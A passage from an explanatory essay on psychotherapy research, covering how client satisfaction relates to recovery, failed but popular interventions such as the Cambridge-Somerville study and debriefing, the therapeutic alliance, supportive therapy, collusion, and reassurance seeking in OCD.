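A client 1.54 standard deviations above average in satisfaction is more satisfied than about 94% of clients, while one 0.31 standard deviations above average in outcome has recovered better than about 62%. The manager has roughly a 38% chance of having picked someone whose recovery was below average, compared with 50% if she had drawn a file at random. If the correlation were 0.3, the expected outcome would be 0.46 standard deviations above average.

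The manager has gained something, then, but much less than the client's enthusiasm would suggest. Even this relies on several assumptions, and some of them are doubtful:

- *Scores follow a bell curve with room at the top.* In Osnabrück the highest possible satisfaction score was only 0.75 standard deviations above the average, and in Trondheim 1.37, so nobody could have been 1.54 above it. The manager would often find several clients tied for first place.
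- *The relationship is a straight line.* It may not be. Being dissatisfied could be a fairly good sign that therapy failed, while the difference between "satisfied" and "very satisfied" means almost nothing.
- *The correlation reflects real recovery.* If all of it comes from mood on the last day, the most satisfied client will have a better symptom score but won't have recovered any better than the rest.

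The correlation between satisfaction and recovery across clients can also mislead someone who uses it to choose between replies. Clients differ in ways that affect both, such as how hopeful they are or how much support they have at home. These differences can produce the correlation even if the replies clients like best do them the least good.

Imagine two bereaved people who each get both replies from the earlier example, on different occasions. Reply A assures them that nothing they did could have mattered, and reply B admits that there may be no answer. The numbers are invented, and run from 0 to 10:

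| | Rating of reply A | Recovery after reply A | Rating of reply B | Recovery after reply B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful daughter | 9 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Despairing son | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Across the four conversations, ratings and recovery have a correlation of 0.88, because the daughter gives high ratings and recovers well whichever reply she gets. But both people prefer reply A and recover better after reply B, so always choosing the better-liked reply would leave them both worse off. Developers who train chatbots on ratings are choosing between replies, so they can't use a correlation across therapy clients to judge whether they are choosing well.

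Real replies don't have to work like this, and some evidence suggests that giving people what they want does help. *The impact of accommodating client preference in psychotherapy* (2018) pools 53 studies with more than 16,000 clients. Clients who received the kind of therapy or conditions they preferred dropped out less often than those who didn't, and their outcomes were 0.28 standard deviations better. But preferring a kind of treatment is different from liking what the therapist says. For example, someone may sensibly choose a demanding therapist and then dislike much of what the therapist says.

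Clients may also rate therapy lower because of discomfort that does them no harm. *No pain no gain revisited* (2024) found that clients' negative experiences in therapy did not predict their symptom outcomes, although clients who reported more negative experiences also reported fewer positive ones. This does not support the idea that therapy has to be painful to work.

### Help that people liked and that didn't work

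In the 1930s the physician Richard Clark Cabot set up what became the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, a programme to keep boys in the factory districts of eastern Massachusetts out of trouble. Schools, churches and the police recommended both "difficult" and "average" boys. According to Northeastern University's *Cambridge Somerville Youth Study*, the researchers matched the boys in pairs and tossed a coin to decide which boy in each pair would get help.

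The treated boys received generous help. McCord (1978), in *A thirty-year follow-up of treatment effects*, reports that over half had tutoring, more than 100 received medical or psychiatric attention, and a quarter went to summer camp. In *Cures That Harm* (2003), she described the programme as carefully designed, adequately funded and well executed, so poor delivery is unlikely to explain what followed.

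Follow-ups in 1948 and 1956 found no measurable effect on offending. In the 1970s, when the men were in their forties, McCord compared 253 who had been in the programme with their 253 matched partners, using court and hospital records, interviews and questionnaires. The treated men had done no better on any outcome and worse on several. According to Northeastern University's summary, they had committed more crimes, been less healthy and died younger. They had still liked the programme, according to *Although the participants liked the program, its measured outcomes were negative* (2022), a blog post about McCord's paper.

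The evidence that the programme failed to help is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. Harm appeared only at the third follow-up, and researchers who compare two groups on many outcomes will find some differences by chance. No one knows for certain how tutoring and summer camp could have shortened lives. In 2016, Zane, Welsh and Zimmerman were still weighing the explanations that McCord and others had suggested (*Examining the Iatrogenic Effects of the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study*).

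The men weren't necessarily wrong to be fond of the programme. A boy could enjoy two weeks at camp even if he was convicted of a crime later. But a man who said the programme had kept him out of prison couldn't know how his life would have gone without it. McCord could estimate the programme's effect, at least on average, because a coin toss had decided which boys took part.

Survivors of accidents and assaults also have difficulty judging psychological debriefing. According to the Society of Clinical Psychology's *Psychological Debriefing for Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder*, people tend to call it helpful shortly afterwards. Zech and colleagues' six trials had mixed results, and the later Cochrane review, which combined randomised trials of single sessions, was more discouraging.

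That review, *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* (Rose, Bisson and colleagues, 2002), compared people who had a single debriefing session with people who had none. PTSD is a lasting reaction to trauma that includes flashbacks and constant alertness. Debriefing did not reduce the severity of PTSD symptoms at any point, and after 6 to 13 months the debriefed group's symptoms were slightly worse, by 0.26 standard deviations. The margin of error ran from 0.01 to 0.50, so the harm could be close to zero. Debriefing did not reduce depression or anxiety either. Rose and colleagues concluded that compulsory debriefing should stop and suggested that services instead check who develops symptoms and treat those people.

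Most people's distress falls in the months after a shock, whether or not they talk to anyone, as it did in every group in Zech and Rimé's experiments. Someone who felt better after attending a debriefing would naturally give the session some of the credit. She may also have been glad of the company that day, a benefit the trials didn't measure. That would be a reason to offer people company, but hardly to compel them to attend.

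Neither case shows how often popular help fails, because people write about these two precisely because the results were so surprising.

### When the scores improve and the client is disappointed

Clients can also improve without being satisfied. *When 'good outcome' does not correspond to 'good therapy'* (De Smet, Von Below and colleagues, 2021) describes four clients from research projects in Ghent and Stockholm. All four had a drop in symptoms too large to be measurement error, yet described the therapy as a disappointment. The researchers chose these cases for the mismatch, so we can't use them to estimate how common it is.

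These four clients may have wanted something that the symptom questionnaire didn't cover, so their disappointment may not have been a mistake about their symptoms. For example, the bereaved daughter could finish counselling sleeping and eating normally, and so score well, without ever having talked about why she told her father to wait. If she came to talk about that, her disappointment would be reasonable.

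Most patients in Iovoli and colleagues' study wanted more than relief from symptoms. Before treatment, each of the 645 patients in Osnabrück agreed on up to five goals with their therapist. Of these patients, 96% had at least one goal about symptoms, such as managing anxiety, so a symptom scale measures something nearly everyone wanted. But 67% also had a goal about personal growth, 60% had one about relationships, and 26% wanted more clarity about who they were or what they wanted from life.

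Symptom scales indirectly capture some progress on relationship goals. Patients who came closer to those goals also tended to have fewer symptoms at the end (a correlation of 0.33, compared with 0.45 for goals about symptoms).

In Osnabrück, satisfaction scores weren't especially good at capturing what symptom scales miss. Satisfaction correlated with how far patients had reached their goals at between 0.18 and 0.34, no more strongly than it correlated with symptoms. The tight clustering of satisfaction scores may partly explain this. Still, a clinic that wants to know whether a client got what she came for would learn more by writing down her goals at the start and reviewing them at the end.

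Therapists probably influence even the goals their patients choose. Some therapists' patients were much more likely than others' to choose a goal about symptoms, and differences between patients explained little of this. The estimate is shaky because only 25 patients lacked such a goal, but it would be surprising if therapists had no influence.

Interviews with clients suggest a longer list of benefits. Mad in America, a website critical of conventional psychiatry, reports on a 2025 meta-analysis in *The Lancet Psychiatry* by Michaela Ladmanová and colleagues, who combined 177 interview-based and other qualitative studies from 24 countries. Clients valued understanding themselves better, feeling more in control of their lives and participating more in social life. All eight researchers had been therapy clients, which probably helped them notice benefits that a checklist leaves out, but may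 also have made them more inclined to believe in those benefits.

Such studies are good evidence of what clients care about, but weaker evidence that therapy provided it. Being more in control is partly a feeling, and the client is the authority on that part. Other people could confirm a fuller social life. Better self-understanding is harder to check, because people can be very sure about themselves and still be wrong. The daughter might leave counselling convinced that she said "let's wait" because she has always been afraid of hospitals, when in fact she had only been busy that week.

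## What does the bond between therapist and client contribute to recovery?

A satisfaction questionnaire covers everything a service does for a client, including her relationship with her therapist. Many therapists believe this relationship is what makes people better. In a 1957 article, *The Necessary and Sufficient Conditions of Therapeutic Personality Change*, the American psychologist Carl Rogers went further and argued that the right kind of relationship is enough on its own.

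Rogers claimed that a client will change if six conditions hold for some time. Two people are in contact, and one of them, the client, is anxious or at odds with herself. The therapist is genuine and doesn't merely act the part. He understands the client's experience from her point of view and feels *unconditional positive regard* for her, meaning that he accepts her whatever she says or feels. The client perceives at least a little of this understanding and acceptance. The therapist doesn't have to diagnose, advise or teach her.

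Anyone who recovers with the help of a self-help book shows that a relationship with a therapist is not necessary for recovery. The claim that the relationship is sufficient is harder to dismiss. If it is true, a warm and understanding listener already provides everything a distressed person needs from a therapist.

### Goals, tasks and bond

Edward Bordin, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, argued in *The Generalizability of the Psychoanalytic Concept of the Working Alliance* (1979) that every kind of therapy depends on an alliance with three parts. Client and therapist agree on the goals of therapy, agree on the tasks each will do to reach them, and form a bond. Researchers now usually call this the *therapeutic alliance*.

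Suppose the bereaved daughter sees a counsellor. She wants to stop lying awake, but he thinks she needs to find out what happened to her father. They don't yet agree on a goal, however much she likes him. If they settle on his goal, he may ask her to open one of the hospital's letters each week, and she may think this is pointless. Bordin believed that a task helps more when the therapist can link it vividly to the client's own sense of what is wrong. The counsellor could suggest that not knowing what happened is partly why she can't sleep, and she might accept that even if she finds him rather stiff.

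Liking matters to the bond, but the bond also varies with the length and methods of therapy. Bordin expected a therapist and client to care more about liking each other if they were going to meet three times a week for years than if they would finish within three months. He also thought that a therapist who gives a client a form for recording when she stood up for herself would develop a different, but not necessarily weaker, bond with her than a therapist who talks about his own feelings.

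A strong alliance can include complaints. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) describes a man's fifth session of CBT for generalised anxiety. The man says he trusts the therapist, as the expert, to show him the best way to get over his worries, and the therapist replies that they need a shared understanding of the problem. The man then calls his thought diary "damned silly stuff". The therapist agrees that the diary is hard work but keeps talking about it, and the man turns out to be afraid of what an honest look at himself might lead to. The therapist could have dropped the diary if he had only wanted the man to like him.

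Agreeing on a goal doesn't guarantee that it is a good one. Bordin notes that prison staff and inmates typically form an alliance too, to get through their time together "with as little upset as possible". A therapist and client can form an alliance with the same aim, which therapists call collusion.

### How closely the alliance follows recovery

Researchers usually measure the alliance by asking clients how far they agree with statements such as "I believe my therapist is genuinely concerned for my welfare" (bond) and "We agree on what is important for me to work on" (goals). Flückiger and colleagues combined 295 independent studies of more than 30,000 patients and found an average correlation of 0.278 between the alliance and the outcome of therapy. Only 2% of the studies found a negative correlation. On average, the alliance accounts for about 8% of the variation in outcomes (0.278² ≈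 0.077).

If alliance and outcome scores both follow bell curves, about 59% of clients with an above-average alliance will have a better than average outcome, compared with 41% of those with a below-average alliance. That is a real difference, but a client who gets on well with her therapist still has a considerable chance of doing worse than average.

Unlike the link between satisfaction and outcome in the San Diego study, this correlation persists when someone other than the client does the rating. The correlation between alliance and outcome was 0.25 when clients rated the alliance and 0.22 when outside observers did, and the figures were the same for ratings of the outcome. A client's good mood on the last day can't be the main reason for the correlation if the correlation is almost as strong when she fills in only one of the forms.

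Rogers would have expected the relationship to matter in every kind of therapy, and the meta-analysis supports him. The correlation was 0.20 in CBT, 0.24 in psychodynamic therapy and 0.26 in humanistic therapy, the tradition Rogers helped to found, but these differences were not statistically significant. The correlation was smaller for people with drug and alcohol problems (0.14) and eating disorders (0.15). The studies varied a great deal, partly because they used 39 different questionnaires. Researchers who report on "the alliance" are not all measuring quite the same thing, since even the four best-known questionnaires share less than half their variation.

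### Does recovery come first?

Clients may think well of their therapists because they are getting better, so a strong alliance could accompany a good outcome without contributing to it. Flückiger and colleagues found that the alliance had a correlation of 0.22 with outcomes when researchers measured it in the first five sessions, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in outcomes. The correlation was 0.30 when they measured the alliance near the end, when clients know how therapy has gone. This difference gives some reason to suspect that improvement strengthens the alliance.

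Some alliance questionnaires also ask about progress. *Views of the therapeutic alliance* analysed 176 clients' answers to three common questionnaires and found that clients seemed to think of the alliance in terms of six components. One was the bond, but two others were "productive work" and "confident progress". As with satisfaction forms, some of the correlation between alliance and outcome may therefore arise because the questionnaires partly measure progress.

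Researchers can deal with part of this problem by looking only at improvement that happens after the client rates the alliance. Klein (2003) describes several early studies that did so. Two, of cognitive therapy for depression with 25 and 32 patients, found no significant link between the alliance and later improvement. In a third, with 54 elderly patients, the link was not significant after the researchers allowed for improvement before the rating. But these studies were too small to settle the matter. With 54 patients, a correlation has to reach about 0.27 to be significant, so a true correlation of 0.22 would usually go undetected.

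In a much larger analysis, *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms*, Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues (2020) analysed each of 17 data sets in the same way, covering 5,350 patients in nine countries. They looked at the first seven sessions. Patients typically reported their symptoms at the start of each session and rated the alliance at the end.

The researchers compared each patient with herself, so that hopeful people who like their therapists and also recover quickly would not distort the result. They asked whether a patient had fewer symptoms than usual after a session in which she had rated the alliance higher than usual. In simplified form, the model is:

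> symptoms at the next session = *a* × alliance at this session + *b* × symptoms at this session + other influences

The coefficient *a* measures how strongly the alliance predicts later symptoms after accounting for the symptoms the patient already had. The estimate was −0.065, with a margin of error from −0.092 to −0.038. When a patient rated the alliance one standard deviation above her usual level, her symptoms at the next session were 0.065 standard deviations below her usual level. A second model predicted the alliance at the end of a session from symptoms at the start. That estimate was −0.148, so patients who arrived feeling worse than usual also rated the alliance lower.

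Flückiger and colleagues conclude that a better alliance and fewer symptoms reinforce each other. Their estimate of the effect of symptoms on the alliance is more than twice their estimate of the reverse effect, but the two aren't directly comparable because they cover different periods. The alliance rating comes about 50 minutes after the symptom report, while the next symptom report usually comes a week after that rating, which gives an effect much more time to fade. The researchers mention a study of CBT for panic disorder in which patients rated the alliance before and after every session. The alliance improved during sessions and slipped back between them, similar to how the closeness in the film experiment faded within two days.

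The effect on symptoms was also weaker in patients with more severe symptoms. For a patient one standard deviation more distressed than average, it would be only about −0.04. Patients who most need help from the relationship may therefore get less from it, at least in the early weeks.

Comparing patients with themselves removes the effect of stable differences such as hopefulness, but not of things that change from week to week. Suppose the daughter hears that her brother doesn't blame her. She might begin to feel better as she talks about it in the next session, rate her counsellor highly at the end, and still feel better a week later. The relationship would then seem to have eased her symptoms, even though the news about her brother was the cause. The patients also filled in both forms themselves. Flückiger and colleagues add that people who see themselves as too friendly may report a strong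 alliance because they think they should.

Other research also suggests that the alliance doesn't merely reflect what sort of people clients are. Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Alliance–Outcome Association Adjusted for Patient Characteristics and Treatment Processes*, combined 60 samples with 6,061 participants. The studies adjusted for clients' characteristics at intake, for other aspects of therapy such as the therapist's competence, or for both. The correlation between alliance and outcome stayed between 0.23 and 0.31 with or without these adjustments. An unmeasured trait could still explain the whole correlation, but that would be surprising when the measured ones explained so little.

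*Learning a Practical Psychotherapeutic Skill in Higher Education in Sweden* cites a meta-analysis in which differences between therapists in their average alliance influenced outcomes more than differences between patients of the same therapist. Some therapists therefore seem to be better than others at forming alliances that help. If alliance were correlated with recovery only because likeable patients recover, the correlation should appear mainly among patients of the same therapist.

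Not every newer study agrees. *Reevaluating the Alliance–Outcome Relationship in the Early Sessions of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* combined two studies with 191 depressed patients and found, in its main model, that the therapeutic relationship and patients' improvement influenced each other. But *The Temporal Associations of Therapeutic Alliance and Manual Adherence*, which followed 98 depressed adults through CBT, found that patients' ratings of the relationship were unrelated to improvement before or after the ratings. Patients who had already improved more described therapy as more helpful at the end (a correlation of 0.30). Patients rated the relationship only in weeks 5 and 22, so the study could easily have missed effects that vary from session to session.

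The alliance probably helps people recover, though only modestly. Some of the correlation between alliance and recovery arises because recovering patients feel more warmly towards their therapists.

### Liking the therapist or agreeing on the work?

If the alliance helps, the benefit could come from the bond, from agreement on goals and tasks, or from both. The answer matters for judging how much comfort contributes, because the bond is the part most like comfort.

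In *Two Aspects of the Therapeutic Alliance*, Webb, DeRubeis and colleagues (2011) studied about a hundred depressed patients who received cognitive therapy in two trials. They separated the bond from agreement on goals and tasks, and compared each with improvement before and after the session in which it was measured. Early agreement predicted later improvement, but the early bond did not. Late in therapy, both were stronger in patients who had already improved. The researchers suggest that, in cognitive therapy, the bond may be more a result of recovery than a cause.

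This makes sense for cognitive therapy, in which patients do a lot of homework. A patient who doesn't see why she should write down her thoughts probably won't do it, however much she likes her therapist. In therapies with fewer set tasks, the bond might matter more.

A study of an online programme for mild to moderate depression offers a partial replication. Some participants had guidance and others worked alone. *Working alliance and adherence mediate the effect of guidance* reports how closely each part of the alliance, measured early in treatment, correlated with the change in depression:

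| Part of the alliance | With guidance | Without guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on tasks | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Agreement on goals | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Bond | 0.00 | 0.19 |

In both groups, agreement on tasks was significantly related to improvement and the bond was not. Among people with guidance, this was the difference Webb and colleagues would predict. Among those who worked through a programme alone, though, the three correlations were nearly the same, and it isn't obvious what a bond means for them. The correlations also relate the early alliance to all the improvement during treatment, including any that came before participants rated the alliance.

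Disagreement about the goals or tasks of therapy also seems more likely than a weakening bond to lead to a *rupture*, a point at which the alliance breaks down. The evidence comes from *Examining the Roles of Goal, Task, and Bond in Therapeutic Alliance Ruptures*, a thesis based on the records of 221 clients at a training clinic.

The bond is hard to separate from agreement on goals and tasks, so it would be wrong to conclude that it does nothing. People who like their therapist are more inclined to accept the tasks he suggests, and a therapist who understands a client will suggest goals she recognises as her own. *Therapeutic alliance, empathy, and genuineness in individual adult psychotherapy* (2018), a meta-analysis of 53 studies, found that the alliance correlated 0.50 with how empathic the therapist seemed and 0.59 with how genuine he seemed. When the same person rates all three, they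 overlap so much that they may not be distinct. If the bond works by making agreement possible, a study that treats the two as competing explanations will attribute the bond's contribution to agreement.

The daughter would probably have refused to open the hospital letters if her counsellor had proposed it in the first five minutes of their first meeting. Three weeks later, when she trusts him, she agrees. Agreement on the task comes just before her improvement, but she would not have agreed without the bond.

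### When support is the whole treatment

Researchers can't randomly assign clients to a strong or a weak bond, but they can assign them to a therapy that consists mostly of support. In *non-directive supportive therapy*, the therapist listens, offers empathy and helps people talk about their experiences and feelings. *Comparative Efficacy of Seven Psychotherapeutic Interventions for Patients with Depression* explains that this therapy does not aim to find solutions or teach new skills. Trials of it are about as close as researchers have come to testing Rogers's claim that the relationship is sufficient.

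*The efficacy of non-directive supportive therapy for adult depression* (Cuijpers, Driessen and colleagues, 2012) combined 31 studies. People who received supportive therapy ended up 0.58 standard deviations less depressed than people in control groups, such as those on a waiting list or receiving their usual care. The average person in supportive therapy therefore did better than about 72% of the control group. Other psychological treatments outperformed supportive therapy by only 0.20 standard deviations.

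Even that small advantage may not be real. Researchers often test a therapy they developed or prefer, and such *allegiance* can affect a trial without anyone cheating. They may train the therapists more thoroughly in their favoured treatment, or tell those providing supportive therapy not to do things any sensible counsellor would do. When Cuijpers and colleagues controlled for allegiance, the difference between supportive therapy and the others disappeared. This doesn't prove that the treatments work equally well. Researchers may prefer a therapy because it works better, and adjusting for their preference could then remove a real difference.

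Cuijpers and colleagues also estimated how much of the total improvement came from each source. National Elf Service's *Non-directive supportive therapy is effective for adult depression, according to new meta-analysis* explains how they did it. They treated improvement in the control groups as the part that happens without therapy, the advantage of supportive therapy over controls as the part common to all therapies, and the advantage of other therapies over supportive therapy as the part due to specific techniques. The published shares imply that the control groups improved by about 0.39 standard deviations:

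| Source of improvement | Size (standard deviations) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Would have happened without therapy | 0.39 | 33.3% |
| Common to all therapies | 0.58 | 49.6% |
| Specific techniques | 0.20 | 17.1% |
| Total | 1.17 | 100% |

The half of recovery attributed to what is "common to all therapies" includes much more than the bond. Someone in supportive therapy also has a regular appointment, an hour to think about her life, the hope that comes from finally doing something, and a task agreed with her therapist, which is to talk about what troubles her. The calculation adds up figures from different sets of trials, and the researchers urged caution. People on a waiting list may also put off other ways of helping themselves because they expect treatment soon, which would make any therapy look better by comparison.

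According to National Elf Service's *Are the specific techniques used by different psychotherapists likely to help people*, Cuijpers and colleagues concluded that supportive therapy has a considerable effect on patients with mild to moderate depression. They added that specific techniques contribute little for these patients, and perhaps nothing for many of them. Their conclusion doesn't apply to severe depression or to problems such as panic and phobias.

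Later research has been somewhat less favourable to supportive therapy. *Comparative Efficacy of Seven Psychotherapeutic Interventions* pooled 198 studies with 15,118 depressed patients. All seven therapies, including supportive therapy, did better than a waiting list, by 0.62 to 0.92 standard deviations. But interpersonal therapy, which works on current relationships and losses, did better than supportive therapy by 0.30 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.05 to 0.54.

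*The efficacy of individual humanistic-experiential therapies for the treatment of depression* describes a larger meta-analysis from 2021, in which supportive counselling was again less effective than other therapies. The difference was not significant, however, when the researchers counted only the trials with a low risk of bias. The article also argues that trials have often used counselling as a poorly defined control for a treatment the researchers prefer. In a more recent review, *Non-directive supportive therapy for depression*, supportive therapy also seems to have often served as the comparison treatment. The review covers 48 randomised trials with 5,075 participants but has only 20 comparisons with a control condition, so most of the trials must have compared supportive therapy with another treatment.

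Rogers's claim therefore has more support than a sceptic might expect. For many people with mild or moderate depression, weeks of attentive, sympathetic conversation are enough to produce real improvement, though not necessarily full recovery.

This seems to conflict with the experiments in which a sympathetic listener did little for people's distress about an upsetting event. But the participants in those experiments were mostly healthy, talked only once for half an hour or less, and had one particular memory to recover from. Depression often involves loneliness and a low opinion of oneself. Sympathy from the same person week after week might help with both, and empathic listeners did ease loneliness in the film experiment. Supportive therapists also give people time to reach a new view of their situation themselves, which a ten-minute conversation hardly allows.

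### Keeping people in therapy

The bond could also help indirectly, if clients who feel comfortable with their therapists keep coming and so get more of whatever else therapy offers.

*Dropout and therapeutic alliance* (2010) combined 11 studies with 1,301 participants and found that clients with a weaker alliance were more likely to drop out. Alliance differed by 0.55 standard deviations between those who stayed and those who left, so the average client who stayed had a stronger alliance than about 71% of those who left. The link was stronger in longer treatments. This fits Bordin's remark about people who expect to work together for years, since a client can tolerate a cold therapist more easily for six weeks than for two years.

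Later estimates are lower than the difference of 0.55, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.27 if equal numbers stay and leave. In the 2018 meta-analysis, the correlation between the alliance and staying in therapy was 0.18, based on 27 studies. This was smaller than the alliance's correlation with scores on the Beck Depression Inventory, a common symptom questionnaire. In the 2020 session-by-session analysis, the early alliance correlated at 0.24 with staying, and this barely changed when the researchers adjusted for how severe patients' symptoms were at the start.

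Some clients leave therapy because they are dissatisfied, others because they have moved house or already feel better. Those who leave because they feel better may have had an excellent alliance with their therapist. A client who has already decided to leave may also rate the alliance low because she has stopped caring about it. The link between alliance and dropout still has some value, but both possibilities make it harder to say how many clients would have stayed if the bond had been better.

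Opiate use rose in Linehan's validation group even though nobody dropped out, so the benefit of keeping a client in therapy depends on what she stays for. If the counsellor's kindness brings the daughter back in the week she opens the first letter, it has helped her, even if it did not directly ease her guilt.

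## When does comfort in therapy become collusion?

Suppose the bereaved daughter arrives for her fourth session with that week's hospital letter unopened. She mentions a quarrel at work, her counsellor asks about it, and they have a friendly hour in which neither brings up her father. The next five sessions go the same way. She avoids the letters, he avoids an awkward conversation, and both look forward to their sessions. In Bordin's terms, they still have a bond but are no longer working toward their goal.

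Therapists call this *collusion*, an unspoken arrangement in which helper and client both avoid what the client needs to face.

### From marriages to hospital wards

*Focus on the blind spots of clinician-patient interactions* (Deliyanidis, Stiefel and colleagues, 2024) traces the term "collusion" to the psychoanalyst Henry Dicks, who wrote in the 1960s about couples whose behaviour made sense only when you looked at both partners. The couple therapist Jürg Willi later popularised the term in his book *Couples in Collusion*.

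Stiefel treated a couple who had both been neglected as children. The husband constantly sought attention and the wife constantly gave it, so neither had to think about what they had missed. When she fell ill and needed care, he couldn't provide it, and she left him. Before her illness, either of them might have said the marriage was fine.

Deliyanidis and colleagues use a strict definition, in which two people share an unresolved problem, are unaware of it, and help each other avoid it. If an anxious patient clings to her therapist and he gets angry because he feels invaded, they aren't colluding, because her problem is with separation and his is with intimacy. By this standard, the daughter's counsellor would be colluding only if he too had an unresolved problem with loss or blame. An outsider could hardly check that, so the looser definition, which requires only that both people avoid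 the subject, is more useful for judging conversations.

Doctors tend to use "collusion" for something more deliberate. Deliyanidis and colleagues reviewed 80 publications on collusion in medical care, and in most of them it meant a secret agreement to withhold information, usually a prognosis. For example, a patient with advanced cancer doesn't ask how long he has, the oncologist doesn't say, and they discuss the next treatment instead. Relatives often join in. Chaturvedi, Loiselle and Chandra (2009), in *Communication with Relatives and Collusion in Palliative Care*, describe a "recovery plot", in which patients and relatives spare each other distress by talking about treatment and recovery but not relapse or death.

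Deliyanidis and colleagues list harms that include false hope, unrealistic treatments and late referral to palliative care. Only 20 of the 80 publications were empirical studies, though, so it is hard to say how often these harms occur.

Collusion can occur without warmth. In one case from the review, a patient asked for assisted suicide because of intense anxiety about separation. The oncologist, who had the same anxiety, harshly refused instead of asking why. The conversation was miserable for both of them, but it let them avoid talking about the fear.

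| Case | What the client avoids | What the helper avoids | What they drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daughter and counsellor | Opening the letters | Pressing someone who is upset | Finding out what happened to her father |
| Cancer patient and oncologist | Hearing the prognosis | Giving it | Planning for the time that is left |
| Patient with unexplained symptoms and doctor, who order more tests | Talking about psychological distress | Raising a subject the patient may resent | Getting help with what may be causing the symptoms |

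In each case both parties avoid something unpleasant, neither says so, and they abandon something the client came for. Without all three, "collusion" is the wrong word. If the daughter had said she couldn't face the letters this month and would rather talk about work, and her counsellor had agreed, they would simply have changed the plan. If she had never wanted to know what happened to her father, they would have had no goal to abandon.

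### When a smooth session is a bad sign

The psychologists Jeremy Safran and Christopher Muran distinguish two ways an alliance can rupture. In a *confrontation rupture*, the client complains, like the man who called his thought diary "damned silly stuff". In a *withdrawal rupture*, the client moves away from the therapist or the work. She may give short answers, change the subject, or agree to a task she doesn't intend to do.

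Suppose the man with the diary had politely taken it home and filled it in on the bus just before his next session. His therapist would have had a more pleasant session but would never have learned what the man was afraid of. Such compliance is hard to spot because it looks just like agreement on tasks, the part of the alliance that predicted improvement in Webb and colleagues' study. It becomes collusion if the therapist half notices, feels relieved and says nothing, instead of asking whether he has been pushing too hard.

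In their introduction to *Unsuccessful Psychotherapies* (2021), Oasi and Werbart cite studies that link unrepaired ruptures to clients dropping out. They also describe a comparison of six cases, some successful and some less so, treated by the same three therapists. Therapist and patient shared a view of the therapy in the successful cases, but their views diverged in the others. These findings give some reason to doubt that most failed therapies are comfortable, though we can't learn much from six cases about how common collusion is.

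Clients also hide things on purpose. Blanchard and Farber (2016), in *Lying in psychotherapy*, surveyed 547 therapy clients online, and 93% said they had lied to their therapist. That figure is less alarming than it sounds because a lie about any of the survey's 58 topics counted. More tellingly, 72.6% had lied about the therapy itself, commonly by pretending to like the therapist's comments or to find therapy effective. Clients typically said they lied to be polite, to avoid upsetting the therapist, or because the topic made them uncomfortable. According to Refinery29's *We're Lying & Keeping Secrets From Our Therapists*, the most common lie, told by 54%, was about how bad they felt.

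A client who praises her therapist's comments to be polite may well do the same on a satisfaction form. According to some of the work that Deliyanidis and colleagues review, enthusiastic staff and patients who want to please may together inflate satisfaction scores in medical care.

### Doubt, reassurance, relief and doubt again

Collusion is hard to test because the people involved don't report it. Researchers have made more progress studying one exchange that can sustain it, in which a frightened person asks for reassurance and someone gives it. Most of this research covers obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which people have unwanted thoughts and feel driven to repeat certain acts, and health anxiety, a persistent fear of being seriously ill.

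Halldorsson and Salkovskis (2017), in *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?*, treat excessive reassurance seeking as an attempt to feel more certain of being safe, much like checking a lock over and over. It runs in a loop:

> doubt → question → reassurance → relief → doubt

In interviews with ten people with OCD and ten with health anxiety, all those with OCD said reassurance usually made them feel better, but only half of those with health anxiety did. People in both groups said the relief soon wore off. One woman with health anxiety described leaving the doctor's consulting room and immediately thinking of something else she should have asked.

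Reassurance can also pass responsibility to someone else. When a woman with OCD was unsure about the bathroom taps, she would call people in, claiming that a tap was doing something odd. They would then be the last to have looked at it, so a flood wouldn't be her fault.

Lucock, Morley and colleagues (1997), in *Responses of consecutive patients to reassurance after gastroscopy*, measured how long relief lasts. They followed hospital patients whose doctors had examined their stomachs with a camera and told them that nothing was seriously wrong. The patients answered questions before the examination, just after the reassurance, and then a day, a week, a month and a year later. At first they worried less and were less convinced that they were ill. In those with high health anxiety, both the worry and the belief were returning within 24 hours, even though the reassurance was competent and based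 on a real examination.

Not everyone relapses like this. Salkovskis and Kobori (2015), in *Reassuringly calm*, asked 153 people with OCD, 50 with panic disorder and 52 with neither about the effects of reassurance. People with either disorder reported that their discomfort and urge to ask returned after the initial relief. Those with neither reported no significant return of discomfort. All the participants were recalling past episodes, but the contrast suggests that reassuring an ordinary worried person is usually harmless.

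The doubt comes back after reassurance, perhaps because someone with OCD is asking for complete certainty, which nobody can give her. *Biased perception and recall of reassurance in medical patients* (1998) found preliminary evidence that very health-anxious people also take in and remember reassurance differently. Cognitive behavioural therapists say that a person who always gets an answer never discovers that the doubt would have faded without one.

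The evidence that relief is brief is stronger than the evidence that reassurance makes the disorder worse. Salkovskis and Kobori found that anxiety returned more strongly in people who sought more reassurance, but people with more stubborn doubts would also ask more often. PsyPost's *How family accommodation impacts anxiety and OCD treatment across the lifespan* reports that 60% of parents of young patients in intensive treatment programmes gave reassurance daily. Patients in these programmes whose families adapted more to their fears had worse symptoms on arrival. Patients improved regardless of how much their families had been adapting, though the treatment may have changed what the families did.

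### What happens when helpers offer support instead

Therapists often ask relatives to stop giving reassurance. The people Halldorsson and Salkovskis interviewed said that when nobody would reassure them they became more frightened, and those with OCD also described feeling angry or abandoned. Most kept asking, or found someone else to ask. Salkovskis and Kobori think that simply telling people that reassurance will worsen their anxiety could harm them, because without treatment reassurance is the only relief they have.

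A relative can instead offer *support*, which here means helping the person bear the distress without answering the question about danger. If a wife asks for the fifth time whether the gas is off, her husband could say that he can see how frightened she is and will sit with her until the fear eases.

In *How Do I Say This?*, Neal and Radomsky (2019) had participants do a kitchen task designed to feel risky while a partner watched. Participants sought the partner's reassurance as they decided whether things were safe. Half the partners declined to give it in the way therapists usually recommend, and half offered support by encouraging participants to cope. Participants rated the supportive partners as much more helpful, by 1.22 standard deviations, so the average rating in that group was higher than about 89% of ratings in the other. But participants with supportive partners asked for reassurance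 only slightly less, by 0.33 standard deviations, and this difference wasn't statistically significant. Anyone who saw only the helpfulness ratings would have greatly overestimated how much support changed what people did.

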